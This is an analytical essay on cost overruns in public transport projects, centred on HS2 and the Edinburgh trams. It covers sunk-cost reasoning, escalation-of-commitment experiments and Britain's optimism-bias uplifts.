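The estimates at the final go-ahead were much more accurate. For 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs averaged only 4 percent above that estimate, and the median difference was 1 percent. Selection would produce this pattern, because the government mostly chooses projects based on the early estimates.

Other explanations fit the pattern. Planners add to projects during planning, and landowners and municipalities demand improvements in return for their cooperation. Local promoters can exaggerate the merits of their favourite schemes, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has studied it in detail. Deception by these outsiders could affect the choice even if the agency's forecasters were honest.

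The spread of the increases suggests that selection was not the main cause. Although the average increase was high, the most common change was close to zero, and half the projects rose by 20 percent or less. If selection had been the main cause, most projects should have become moderately more expensive. Costs rose for about 70 percent of projects, slightly fewer than if the government had always picked the cheaper-looking of two equally expensive candidates. This comparison is rough because it assumes that honest estimates are too high as often as they are too low.

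Eliasson thinks that it may be impossible to separate the causes, and that this matters little because governments should reconsider projects when better estimates arrive, whatever the cause. This is reasonable advice for a government deciding what to build, but less helpful for one deciding whether to punish forecasters.

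## High Speed 2: why underestimated projects continue once begun

Eliasson's advice to reconsider a project when better estimates arrive is hard to follow once construction has started. In Britain, the estimated cost of High Speed 2 (HS2), a high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, has quadrupled in real terms since 2012. Conservative and Labour governments have reviewed it several times, and each time chose to continue the London to Birmingham section.

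The estimates in the table come from the UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), by Sir Stephen Lovegrove, a former senior civil servant. They cover only Phase 1, from London to Birmingham, and include the allowance officials made for risk at the time. The spending figures cover the whole programme and mix prices from different years.

| Year | Decision | Planned route | Phase 1 estimate (2019 prices) | Spent by then |
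|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Ministers approve the scheme | London to Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds | £20.5bn | under £1bn |
| 2013 | Ministers put Phase 1 to Parliament | the same | £26.8bn | under £1bn |
| 2020 | Ministers order the main construction | the same | £44.6bn | £8bn to £9bn |
| 2023 | Ministers cancel the northern leg | London to Birmingham | £54bn | about £25bn |
| 2026 | Ministers decide to finish Phase 1 | London to Birmingham | £82.2bn | £46.8bn |

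The forecast overrun depends heavily on the baseline, as it did in the Netherlands and Sweden. It is 84 percent against the 2020 estimate, 207 percent against the 2013 estimate and 301 percent against the 2012 estimate.

### The first estimates and the act of Parliament

The original plan was a Y-shaped network, with branches from Birmingham to Manchester and Leeds (Phase 2). Newswav's *HS2 cost increase is ‘terrible news’, says rail boss* puts the first estimate for the whole network at £32.7 billion in 2011 prices. Ministers wanted more rail capacity and faster growth outside London. They expected the first trains to run in 2026, according to Railway Pro's *HS2 costs and timelines sharply revised*.

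A British railway of this size needs its own act of Parliament. People along the route can ask for changes while the bill is going through, and those along HS2's route won many. In May 2016 Jeremy Heywood, the country's most senior civil servant, told the chancellor in a memo, the Cabinet Office's *HS2*, that the length of tunnel on Phase 1 had grown from 20 to 48 kilometres, largely to hide the trains from local people. His second memo, the Cabinet Office's *HS2 Periodic Update*, added that the line's average depth had increased from 2.9 to 10.7 metres below ground, so builders would have to move far more earth.

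Heywood put the most likely cost of Phase 1 at £25.7 billion, against a budget of £24.7 billion in 2015 prices. He thought that savings could close the gap but that the bill had already "locked in" most of the expensive design. MPs had passed the bill in March 2016 by 399 votes to 42, and it became law in February 2017.

The extra tunnels support Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's view that changes in scope drive overruns. Flyvbjerg would answer that anyone planning a railway through the English countryside should have expected residents to object. But the 2016 estimate already included these concessions, so they cannot explain the later increases.

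### The go-ahead in 2020

By 2019 officials had concluded that HS2 Ltd, the state-funded company responsible for the railway, could not build Phase 1 within its budget. Boris Johnson's government asked Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd, to review the options. He and almost all of his panel recommended building the whole network, and ministers agreed in February 2020.

Officials advised that Phase 1 alone would be low value for money, so the case for starting it rested on the benefits of the full network. But the designs for Phase 2 were much less advanced and its costs less certain. Lovegrove thought officials should have made this clearer to ministers.

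Lovegrove also criticised how officials described the risk. They told ministers that the budget could absorb the cost increases seen in 70 to 75 percent of comparable projects. This attempted outside view implied that ministers need worry only if HS2 was among the worst quarter. Lovegrove thought no such comparison could be made reliably, because the designs were immature and few projects were of similar scale. The advice also left out the option of delaying construction to improve the designs or contracts.

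Ministers had at least one clear warning, a dissenting report published in January 2020 by Lord Berkeley, the deputy chair of Oakervee's panel. Berkeley disputed the costs and doubted that HS2 Ltd could manage the work. The rest of the panel dismissed his figures. Lovegrove found that Berkeley had been right about the company and much closer on cost than the official estimate, although there was good reason to doubt his method, and he did not identify the causes of some later increases.

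### The cancellation of 2023 and the reset

In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cancelled Phase 2. He argued that costs had more than doubled and that people had travelled less for business since the pandemic. The government had already cut most of the leg to Leeds in 2021. Sunak kept Phase 1, where construction was well under way.

The cancellation reduced the value of what remained. HS2's trains will now continue north of Birmingham on existing track, where the platforms are too short for the planned 400-metre trains. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), 200-metre trains would have fewer seats than those already running on the line. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) cites the committee's 2024 finding that Phase 1 alone was very poor value for money.

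Mark Wild, the new chief executive of HS2 Ltd, concluded in March 2025 that construction had begun too soon and that the company had failed to control its costs. He and the Department for Transport redid the estimates, a process they call the reset. In May 2026 the department announced an estimated cost of £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion. This counts past spending in the prices of the time and future spending in 2025 prices, so it excludes future inflation. In 2019 prices the estimate is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, compared with £35 billion to £45 billion in 2020. The low end has risen by 103 percent and the high end by 83 percent.

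In *HS2 reset*, a statement to MPs, transport secretary Heidi Alexander attributed two thirds of the increase to misunderstood work, underestimation and inefficiency, and the rest to inflation. She expects trains between west London and Birmingham to start between 2036 and 2039, and the full line from Euston in central London to open between 2040 and 2043. She cut the top speed from 360 to 320 kilometres per hour. HS2 Ltd estimates that this will save £1 billion to £2.5 billion, but slower journeys will reduce the benefits by about £1.3 billion. If the savings are at the low end of that range, they will be smaller than the lost benefits.

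At the end of 2026, the new figures are still provisional. HS2 Ltd has been renegotiating its main construction contracts and does not expect a firm budget and timetable until spring 2027. The northern leg between Birmingham and Manchester may also return. Andy Burnham, who opposed its cancellation, is now prime minister, and *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reports that his government plans to restore it.

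### Whether anyone knew that the estimates were too low

Heywood's memos are the best evidence of what senior officials believed while the bill was before Parliament. The government released them in June 2026 under freedom of information law, in the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2* (2026). They show that officials knew Phase 1 was about £1 billion over budget and looked expensive by international standards. But Heywood called HS2 Ltd professional and well led, and believed that its tunnels and viaducts cost about as much as similar ones elsewhere. He wrote this privately to a chancellor who had asked for savings, so he had little reason to hide a worse figure.

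Doug Thornton and Andrew Bruce, two former HS2 Ltd managers who left in 2016, told British journalists that the company had understated the cost of buying land while Parliament was considering the bill. HS2 Ltd denied misleading Parliament. If Thornton and Bruce are right, some people in the company knew that part of the estimate was wrong. But land is only a small part of the total and could not account for its later doubling.

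In the best-documented whistleblower case, HS2 Ltd ended the contract of Stephen Cresswell, who analysed cost risks, in September 2022, more than five years after Parliament passed the act. Cresswell claimed that an executive had told him to "disregard" his forecasts of rising costs, according to HR Magazine's *Former HS2 whistleblower wins £320k*. Hearty's *The HS2 company pays out £319,000 for its mistreatment of a whistleblower* reports that the company admitted ending his contract and passing him over for two other roles in connection with his concerns. The Employment Tribunal awarded him £319,070.95, mainly for lost earnings, in *Stephen Cresswell v HS2 Limited* (2025). The case establishes that HS2 Ltd mistreated someone who warned about costs, but his claim that staff manipulated the forecasts to secure funding remains an allegation.

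The official reviews describe poor estimating and weak scrutiny more than deceit. *What went wrong on HS2*, from the Institution of Civil Engineers, cites a 2025 review in which James Stewart, a former government infrastructure adviser, blamed the company's repeated failure to produce reliable estimates. People Lovegrove interviewed said the company's leaders had become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail. One board member had complained in 2019 that the information given to the board obscured bad news. Lovegrove found no reason to doubt the integrity of the civil servants involved, but he looked mostly at the years after 2018 and did not try to explain why the estimates were so wrong. On this evidence, optimism is easier to show than misrepresentation, at least up to 2017.

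### When a bad project is worth finishing

Taxpayers cannot get back the money that HS2 has already spent, whether or not the government finishes it. Economists call this a sunk cost and advise ignoring it. A government should finish a project if:

Future benefits > cost to finish − cost of stopping

Stopping has a cost because somebody must make the sites safe and compensate the contractors. Finishing the project avoids that expense.

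Suppose a promoter estimates that a railway will cost 100 and bring benefits of 120. The government approves it, but the true cost is 200. The next table shows the benefit-cost ratio of finishing the railway from different stages of construction, first if stopping is free and then if stopping costs 45 percent of what the government has spent. The 45 percent is HS2 Ltd's central estimate for clearing up after its civil engineering and station works.

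| Spent so far | Left to spend | Ratio if stopping is free | Cost of stopping | Ratio with that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.80 | 22.5 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 120 | 1.00 | 36 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 | 45 | 2.18 |
| 150 | 50 | 2.40 | 67.5 | finishing is cheaper than stopping |

The government would have rejected the railway if it had been given an honest estimate of 200. Once it has spent 80, or about 55 if stopping is expensive, finishing the railway is better than stopping. Both figures are below the original budget of 100, so the railway can become worth finishing before anyone has seen an overrun. The public still ends up 80 worse off than if construction had never begun.

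A promoter needs to keep the estimate low only until so much has been spent that finishing the project looks better than cancelling it. Joe Cahill seems to have had this in mind when he hurried the Sydney Opera House into construction. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, openly recommended the tactic in a 2013 newspaper column about an over-budget bus terminal. He called the first budget a down payment and advised digging until the city had no choice but to pay for the rest. Finishing can look just as worthwhile when the low estimate was an honest mistake, so a promoter's motives can't be inferred from a government's decision to finish.

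Ignoring sunk costs is safe only if the estimate of the remaining cost is sound. If the promoter reports at every review that only 60 is left to spend, a railway with benefits of 120 will pass every time, even after it has cost 300. Something like this happened with HS2. In October 2025, after more than five years of construction, the project had £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion left to spend. Allowing for inflation, that is about as much as officials in 2020 had expected the whole of Phase 1 to cost.

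### How the government justified finishing HS2

The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026) applies this reasoning. It excludes past spending, compares finishing with cancelling, and concludes that the benefit-cost ratio for finishing probably exceeds 1.5, with a full range of 1.5 to 6.4. If the government had known the current costs in 2020, the ratio would have been between 0.3 and 0.4, so on the department's figures HS2 should not have gone ahead, even though it is now worth finishing.

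The result depends heavily on the cost of cancelling. Mark Wild (2026), in *HS2 cancellation cost advice*, put it at £33 billion to £58 billion in 2025 prices. At the midpoints of both ranges, finishing would cost about £54 billion and cancelling about £45 billion, so the railway would need benefits of about £9 billion to be worth finishing. If cancelling cost £33 billion, the railway would need benefits of about £21 billion, and the ratio would be less than half as high. Auditors noted that HS2 Ltd's estimate of the cost of cancelling had more than quadrupled since 2023, and that this was a major reason the ratio had risen even as the railway became more expensive.

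Wild's figure is hard to check because no Western country has cancelled a comparable project at this stage. HS2 Ltd has started 45 viaducts and 132 bridges and dug 46 miles of tunnel. If the project were cancelled, current law would require the company to demolish what it has built and restore the land, which in places would cost more than the original construction. Wild assumed that Parliament would relax this rule, and that the company would cap tunnels and make unfinished structures safe. He then added 66 percent for optimism bias, the uplift that British rules recommend for unusual engineering projects at an early stage. If he applied it to the whole sum, the range without it would have been about £20 billion to £35 billion.

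An uplift normally makes a project look worse, but an uplift to the cost of stopping makes finishing look better. The estimate also came from the company that would have closed if ministers had cancelled the railway. Neither point shows that the figure is too high. Wild considered it conservative, warned that nobody could estimate it accurately and told the department how much it affected the ratio. But ministers could have judged it better if somebody with no stake in HS2 had also estimated the cost of stopping.

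A government may also have reason to cancel some projects that are worth finishing. If promoters know that the government always finishes what it starts, they have an incentive to submit low estimates. Cancelling one project may therefore save more on future projects than it loses on that one. But ministers bear the loss at once, while the savings come later and are invisible. They may find it easier to follow a rule set in advance. The Office for Value for Money, a British government body, has proposed that any very large project that exceeds its agreed funding should go through a fundamental reset.

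### Experiments on escalation of commitment

People also continue with failing projects when the figures do not justify it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play a manager in a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told each student how the chosen division had done over the next five years and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two.

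When the first investment had gone badly, students who had made it themselves gave the same division $13.1 million on average, while those who had inherited it gave $9.4 million. When it had gone well, the averages were $9.2 million and $8.4 million. Staw thought the students who had made the failed investment were trying to prove their decision right. The money was imaginary, though, and nobody's career was at risk.

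Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), tested whether past spending alone makes people more willing to continue a project. They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane that radar could not detect, when a competitor had just started selling a better one. When the $1 million would complete a $10 million project, 41 of 48 people (85 percent) agreed to spend it, compared with 10 of 60 (17 percent) when the project had not started.

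In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer had a university theatre sell season tickets at three prices, which it assigned at random among the first 60 buyers. Those who paid the full $15 attended an average of 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who received a discount. The difference disappeared in the second half. This is better evidence than the aircraft story because the buyers spent their own money, but the effect was much smaller.

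Another weakness of the aircraft story is that the project on which more money had been spent was also 90 percent complete. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two factors in 1993 and found that people responded to how close the project was to completion and hardly at all to the money spent. Wanting to finish a project can be sensible if little work remains. It would be a mistake to assume this of HS2 because most of the budget is gone. Alexander told MPs that the company had used most of its earlier budget to complete about a third of the project.

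Later research supports the idea that sunk costs have a real but modest effect. In the Many Labs project of 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples how likely they would be to attend a football match in freezing weather. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket said they were more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, which means the average person in the paying group was keener than about 62 percent of the other group. In a 2007 study by Daniel Friedman and colleagues, computer game players who had paid more to reach an island stayed only slightly longer to dig for treasure, and not consistently. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled studies of escalating commitment in 2012 and found that past spending and responsibility for the original decision both tended to increase commitment.

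Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput tested the effect of responsibility outside the laboratory in a 1997 study. They followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that a bank admitted to more bad loans after its senior managers left. HS2 fits this pattern, since the largest increase in its estimate came after a new government and a new chief executive took over. New leaders also gain from a high estimate, because they can blame their predecessors for it and take credit for beating it. Wild aims to finish for £93.2 billion, below the middle of the announced range.

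The government's formal case for finishing HS2 did not include sunk costs. If escalation affected the decision, it probably did so earlier, by influencing how seriously ministers and officials took warnings about the remaining cost.

### Lock-in

Even ministers with no attachment to a project may find it hard to stop. HS2 Ltd has contracts with four groups of construction companies. It tried to renegotiate the contracts in 2024 and failed, partly because it did not know well enough what work the companies had done or what it had cost. It also wanted the companies to take on more risk, and they saw no advantage in that. Under its new approach, HS2 Ltd may pay the companies more if they finish early and efficiently.

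Land also makes a project hard to stop. Three years after the northern leg's cancellation, the Department for Transport still had no strategy for selling the land it no longer needed, and it may have to offer about 350 properties back to their former owners. More than 500 boreholes needed filling, although main construction on that leg had never started. Stopping this early was still far cheaper than stopping Phase 1 would be. The cancelled leg had cost £2.6 billion by March 2026. Governments sometimes abandon a project even after heavy construction has begun, as the US Congress did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas.

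Jobs and local plans give a project supporters who would lose if it were cancelled. HS2 Ltd predicts 30,000 new jobs and 41,000 homes in the West Midlands over ten years. The High Speed Rail Group (2026), which represents companies in the industry, responded to the October budget by asking the government to provide for HS2 in its plans for Euston. Politicians also stake their reputations on finishing. Officials told Lovegrove that ministers had put significant pressure on them to keep HS2 moving, and Alexander presented its completion as proof that Britain can build big things.

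Building a project in phases can lock a government in twice, because each phase helps to justify the other. In 2020 the expected benefits of the northern leg helped to justify Phase 1. Now that Phase 1 is under construction, an extension to Manchester would make better use of it, and the government has already spent part of what a London to Manchester line would cost, so that part no longer counts in the decision. The extension may well be worthwhile on those terms. But its first estimate deserves particular suspicion, because Phase 1 might never have gone ahead without the expected benefits of a northern leg that the government later cancelled.

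California's high-speed railway has followed a similar course. In 2008 voters approved $9.95 billion of bonds for a line that would carry passengers from San Francisco to Los Angeles in two hours and 40 minutes. Its promoters expected it to cost about $33 billion in 2008 prices and to open in 2020. In its 2024 business plan, the state's High-Speed Rail Authority put the cost at $89 billion to $128 billion, including inflation, and planned to open only a 171-mile section through the Central Valley, between Merced and Bakersfield, by 2033. Construction started there in 2015, partly because federal grants required it. The federal government withdrew about $4 billion in 2025, and the state legislature responded by promising the railway $1 billion a year until 2045.

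## The Edinburgh trams: Britain's correction for optimism put to the test

The estimates for HS2 were too low even though the British Treasury has told officials since 2003 to correct for optimism. They do this by adding an uplift, a percentage that offsets the optimism found in past estimates. The Department for Transport published uplifts for roads and railways in 2004, and consultants first used them that year on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The city's trams later went far over budget, and a public inquiry examined how their promoter had cut the uplift to zero.

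### From judgement to past projects

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) traces the British rules to a 2002 review of 50 completed public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald for the Treasury. The review recommended starting with a high uplift and lowering it as managers brought the risks under control. The uplift on construction costs started at 66 percent for unusual ("non-standard") civil engineering and could fall to 6 percent, while for standard civil engineering it could fall from 44 percent to 3 percent.

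These figures rested on thin data, with 13 projects in the non-standard class and three, all of them roads, in the standard class. Mott MacDonald also divided each uplift among its causes, attributing 35 percent of the non-standard uplift to inadequate business cases and only 2 percent to procurement. A promoter who solved every procurement problem would therefore have reduced the uplift by about 1.3 percentage points (2 percent of 66).

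The Treasury built these findings into the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its manual for judging spending proposals. It told officials to use data from past projects to raise their estimates of costs, lower their estimates of benefits and assume that the benefits would arrive later. It also let them reduce the adjustment as they became more confident in their cost estimates. This was a weakness, since the adjustment was supposed to correct overconfidence.

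Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport relied more on the record of finished projects. It used reference class forecasting, a formal version of Kahneman's outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar finished projects, broad enough for reliable statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The British rail class had 46 projects and served for metros, trams and high-speed lines alike.
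2. Find out how the cost overruns in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and add the uplift that matches the risk of overrun the funder will accept.

The second step produces a curve showing how large an uplift would have kept a given share of past projects within budget. The table gives some points on the British curves, in constant prices and measured from the decision to build.

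| Accepted risk of overrun | Roads | Bridges and tunnels | Rail | Budget for a £100m railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 23% | 40% | £140m |
| 20% | 32% | 55% | 57% | £157m |
| 10% | 45% | – | 68% | £168m |

Half of the past railways had overrun by more than 40 percent, so a new one needs 40 percent added to its estimate for an even chance of staying within budget. A tenth had overrun by more than 68 percent, so a funder who accepts only a 10 percent risk must add 68 percent. The curve does not show what will go wrong, and the chosen level of risk does not show how large an overrun would be if one occurred.

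Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent level for funders with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, and a higher level for a funder with only one. Even a funder with many railways might run slightly short at the 50 percent level, because its total bill depends on the average overrun (44.7 percent for rail in the 2002 study) rather than the median.

### The first use, on Line 2

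In October 2004 the engineering consultancy Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter was tie, a company owned by the City of Edinburgh Council, which had set it up to deliver transport projects. Tie estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for contingencies and optimism bias, for a total of about £320 million.

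Arup replaced that allowance with the new rail uplifts. This gave a budget of £400 million (£255 million × 1.57) for a 20 percent risk of overrun, or £357 million (£255 million × 1.40) for a 50 percent risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the decision to build and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage. It also thought tie's reasons for using a smaller uplift were weak.

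Flyvbjerg concluded that Arup had given the Scottish Parliament a more reliable estimate. That is plausible, but nobody can check it against a final cost, because the council never built Line 2 as a separate project.

### What the council approved and what it got

The council instead planned to build a network in phases. On 20 December 2007 it approved the final business case for Phase 1a, from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven, on the coast. The Scottish government was to pay £500 million and the council £45 million. The figures in the table come mainly from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25*, which sets out the findings of the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Lord Hardie.

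| Date | Route | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | £498m | Approved estimate, with £545m available |
| May 2008 | Airport to Newhaven | £512m | Budget when tie signed the contracts |
| 2011 | Airport to York Place | £776m | Budget after a dispute with the contractors |
| 2017 | Airport to York Place | £776.7m | Final cost reported by the council |
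| 2023 | Airport to York Place | £835.7m | Hardie's best estimate of the final cost |
| 2019 | York Place to Newhaven | £207.3m | Estimate for the missing section |

The council had expected trams to run to Newhaven by the summer of 2011. They started running on 31 May 2014, but only as far as York Place in the city centre. The rest of the line opened in June 2023, according to The Edinburgh Reporter (2023). Hardie added the estimated cost of that section to his figure for the first and got a total of more than £1,043 million, nearly twice the £545 million budget.

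Hardie's figure for the shorter line is higher than the council's partly because he included the cost of borrowing to cover the overrun and work that the council had charged to other budgets. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52 percent in real terms. The reported £776.7 million cost of the shorter line is also 52 percent above the £512 million budget, but that budget was for the longer line. In the business case, the expected benefits were 1.77 times the cost. Hardie found that at £776 million the shorter line's benefits would have been less than its cost.

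### How the promoter removed the uplift

In 2005, when tie drafted an earlier business case, the available funding exceeded the base estimate by 54 percent. tie classed the trams as standard civil engineering, whose 44 percent uplift fitted within the funding. The 66 percent uplift for non-standard engineering and the department's 57 percent for rail would both have exceeded it. The choice of comparable projects therefore decided whether the trams looked affordable, and tie chose the class made up of three roads. It claimed to be 95 percent certain of staying within the funding, although the rail data suggested that the risk of overrun was about four times the 5 percent this implied.

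Some evidence suggests that tie wanted to keep the uplift small. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, Bourke, tie's risk manager until 2007, testified that the non-standard uplift "would just compromise the deliverability of the system" or alarm funders. He also said that officials at Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, had discussed the classification with him. The official he named denied any involvement.

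tie then cut the uplift from 44 to 24 percent, arguing that it had made progress in managing 237 identified risks. By the end of 2006 it had removed the uplift altogether and relied on its own risk analysis. For such an analysis, staff list what might go wrong and estimate the probability and cost of each problem. A computer then simulates many combinations and calculates, for example, the allowance that would be enough in 90 percent of them. The result looks objective, but the staff who supply the probabilities may be as optimistic as those who wrote the original estimate.

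A project paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, conceded that replacing the uplift in this way was "not strictly correct in mathematical terms". tie nevertheless argued that its 90 percent allowance was more cautious than the official rule for late-stage estimates, which was to take the average simulated cost of the risks and add 6 percent to the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this for Phases 1a and 1b together:

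- tie's base cost was £528.4 million and its 90 percent risk allowance £51.6 million.
- The average simulated risk was £38.6 million, which brought the total to £567.0 million.
- Six percent of that total was £34.0 million, so the official rule required an allowance of £72.6 million.

tie's allowance was therefore £21 million too small. But the official rule was also far too lenient. An allowance of £72.6 million is about 14 percent of the base cost, whereas the department's own rail curve called for 40 percent just for an even chance of staying within budget. The 6 percent was the same as Mott MacDonald's lowest figure for non-standard projects, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the data did not support it. A promoter who followed the rules exactly would still have had a budget that was much too low.

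The two experts considered tie's handling of risk broadly typical of similar projects at the time. They thought its staff had not understood optimism bias, since tie expected the bias to disappear once it awarded the contracts. Flyvbjerg was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write the guidance that tie disregarded, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

### What councillors did not hear

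tie's plan for controlling costs was to finish the designs and move the underground pipes and cables before hiring a builder. The builder could then offer a firm price. By late 2007 both jobs were badly behind schedule, but tie pressed on. In a statement published by The Edinburgh Reporter (2023), Hardie called the £498 million estimate "an aspirational figure" that tie's chairman had selected. In his view, councillors should have received a range.

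In February 2008 tie revised its budget to cover £21.65 million of cost increases, mostly higher prices for the contractors. It cut £3 million from the budget for moving pipes and cables and reduced the risk allowance from just under £49 million to £30.3 million, leaving the estimated total unchanged. Moving money from the risk allowance to the contractors' prices is legitimate if the contractors take over a risk in return, but these contractors had not. Hamill, who had replaced Bourke as risk manager, warned his colleagues of this in an email on the day of the revision.

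tie then switched from an allowance that would be enough in 90 percent of simulations to one that would be enough in 80 percent, which saved another £3 million. The 80 percent level was normal for such projects, but the council had approved the estimate on the stricter basis, and Hardie found no evidence that tie had explained the change. In May, after signing the contracts, managers told Hamill to take out a further £1.3 million. He replaced formulas in the spreadsheet with fixed numbers and told colleagues by email that he had "pockled" it, a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty. He added that this would help to get the result past the council, "as I doubt they will notice what I have done".

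Senior council officials also gave councillors false information. On 1 May 2008 the chief executive reported that 95 percent of the combined cost of construction and vehicles was fixed, and that the work on pipes and cables was on time and within budget. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry found both statements untrue. The builders' solicitor was worried enough about the errors to telephone a lawyer on the other side, who replied that the council had its own legal advisers. On 30 April the builders had demanded another £12 million, but nobody mentioned this to councillors at the meeting the next day. Officials had also not offered councillors the option of postponing the contract until the designs were ready.

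The contract assumed, among other things, that the pipes and cables would be cleared on schedule. Both sides knew when they signed that some of its assumptions were false. Each departure from the assumptions entitled the builders to more money, and they generally could not continue the affected work until the two sides agreed on a price. In one 700-metre stretch, 302 pipes, cables and similar obstacles remained after an earlier contractor had supposedly finished clearing it. Work had almost stopped by late 2010, and the council settled with the builders the next year.

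Hardie considered this contract the main cause of the overrun, and he blamed tie and council officials rather than councillors. He thought even an honest risk allowance would have fallen far short of the final cost. The 2008 reductions he identified total roughly £23 million, compared with an overrun of more than £230 million. But they were enough to hide that the project was becoming riskier, when councillors could still have delayed, shortened or cancelled the line.

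The evidence points to both optimism and misrepresentation. The inquiry found that in December 2007 tie's staff sincerely but wrongly believed that the builders had agreed to bear the cost of design changes. By May 2008 they knew, or should have known, that this was untrue, and some of them were concealing changes to the risk figures. They also had a reason to keep the project going, because tie had no other projects left and feared that it would lose the government grant if there was a delay, though Hardie found no factual basis for that fear.

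Outside reviewers did not prevent this. In June, Audit Scotland (2007), the public spending watchdog, reported that tie's management arrangements "appear sound", but tie had withheld two slides showing that the designs were late. Scottish ministers, who had wanted to cancel the trams but lost a vote in Parliament, then stopped Transport Scotland from scrutinising the final business case. Some council officials wanted experienced consultants to review the risks, but tie persuaded their superiors to accept a shorter government review.

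### Whether uplifts make estimates more accurate

Edinburgh shows what can happen when a promoter avoids the uplift, but not how accurate the estimate would have been with it. The 2004 rail uplifts can still be applied to the base cost of Phase 1a, about £449 million in the final business case.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Budget for Airport to Newhaven |
|---|---|
| 50% | £629m |
| 20% | £705m |
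| 10% | £754m |

All three budgets are well above the £545 million available but below the £776.7 million that the council reported for the shorter line, which includes inflation during the delays. The uplift would have given councillors good reason to reconsider, even though the resulting budget would still have been too low.

HS2's overrun is also discouraging, because officials had checked its 2020 budget against the record of comparable projects. Two overruns do not refute the method, since a budget set at a 20 percent risk of overrun should be exceeded one time in five. A proper test would count how many of all British projects approved with such budgets exceeded them. If far more than a fifth did, the uplifts were too small. Neither the inquiry nor its experts made this count.

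A fall in the average overrun would be weaker evidence, because an uplift automatically reduces measured overruns. A railway with a base estimate of 100 and a final cost of 145 has an overrun of 45 percent. A 40 percent uplift raises the estimate to 140, and the overrun falls to less than 4 percent, although the railway still costs 145. The higher estimate is still useful if it leads the funder to reject a bad project or set aside enough money.

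Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail data with a larger, more recent set. The uplifts based on the new data were lower at the 40 percent confidence level and higher at the 80 percent level. The old uplifts were therefore too small for a cautious funder, who needs to allow for the worst projects.

Some planners, and Flyvbjerg himself, worry that managers will spend an allowance simply because it is there. The trams support this concern in two ways. In 2008 tie used part of its risk allowance to pay the builders more before construction had started. The council finished the shorter line within its 2011 budget, according to its own figures, but that budget included a generous settlement based on no detailed calculation. The share of profit and overheads for Bilfinger, one of the builders, rose from a projected 7.2 percent to 21.2 percent. A project with a large enough budget can therefore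 avoid an overrun and still waste money. Flyvbjerg suggests making contingency money hard to draw on, and writing contracts under which builders share both savings and overruns.

Promoters can also argue the uplift down, as tie did. The 2004 guidance allowed reductions only on firm evidence, such as a team's documented record of beating the average. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that he had never seen a reduction turn out to be justified. A promoter could also cancel a 40 percent uplift by cutting the base estimate by 29 percent, since 71 × 1.4 is about 100. To deal with deliberate misstatement, Flyvbjerg proposed in 2006 to reward accurate forecasts and punish misleading ones.

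Even an honest forecaster may struggle to choose the comparable projects, because a narrow class seems more relevant but has fewer projects, which can easily give a false picture. tie compared its trams with seven light rail schemes in Britain and Ireland, none of which had overrun by more than 25 percent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had data on 63 light rail projects, about 6 percent of which had overrun by 143 percent or more. They found light rail statistically similar to other rail and advised forecasters to combine the two. The choice is hardest for projects that use new technology, because they have few precedents.

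A uniform uplift also leaves the ranking of projects within a class unchanged, so the project with the most flattering estimate still looks best. A funder can use the uplift to reject railways that are not worth their likely cost, but not to identify which promoter has exaggerated most.

### The rules in 2026

Hardie recommended in 2023 that every version of a business case include an allowance for optimism, that outside consultants review it, and that governments update the uplifts at least every five years. He also asked Scottish ministers to consider damages and a criminal offence for misleading reports. The Scottish Government replied that it was considering all his recommendations in detail. It added that nine of his ten headline causes of failure related to the council and tie, and one to ministers.

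The Treasury rewrote the Green Book in February 2026, and the new edition is 40 percent shorter, according to *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026). The update notes to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, updated 2026) record a further change, to the discounting rules, in October. Government departments and their agencies must still adjust explicitly for optimism when they propose significant spending. According to the OTR Group's *Optimism Bias*, a company's guide to the rules, they must raise estimates of costs and durations and lower estimates of benefits before calculating a benefit-cost ratio.

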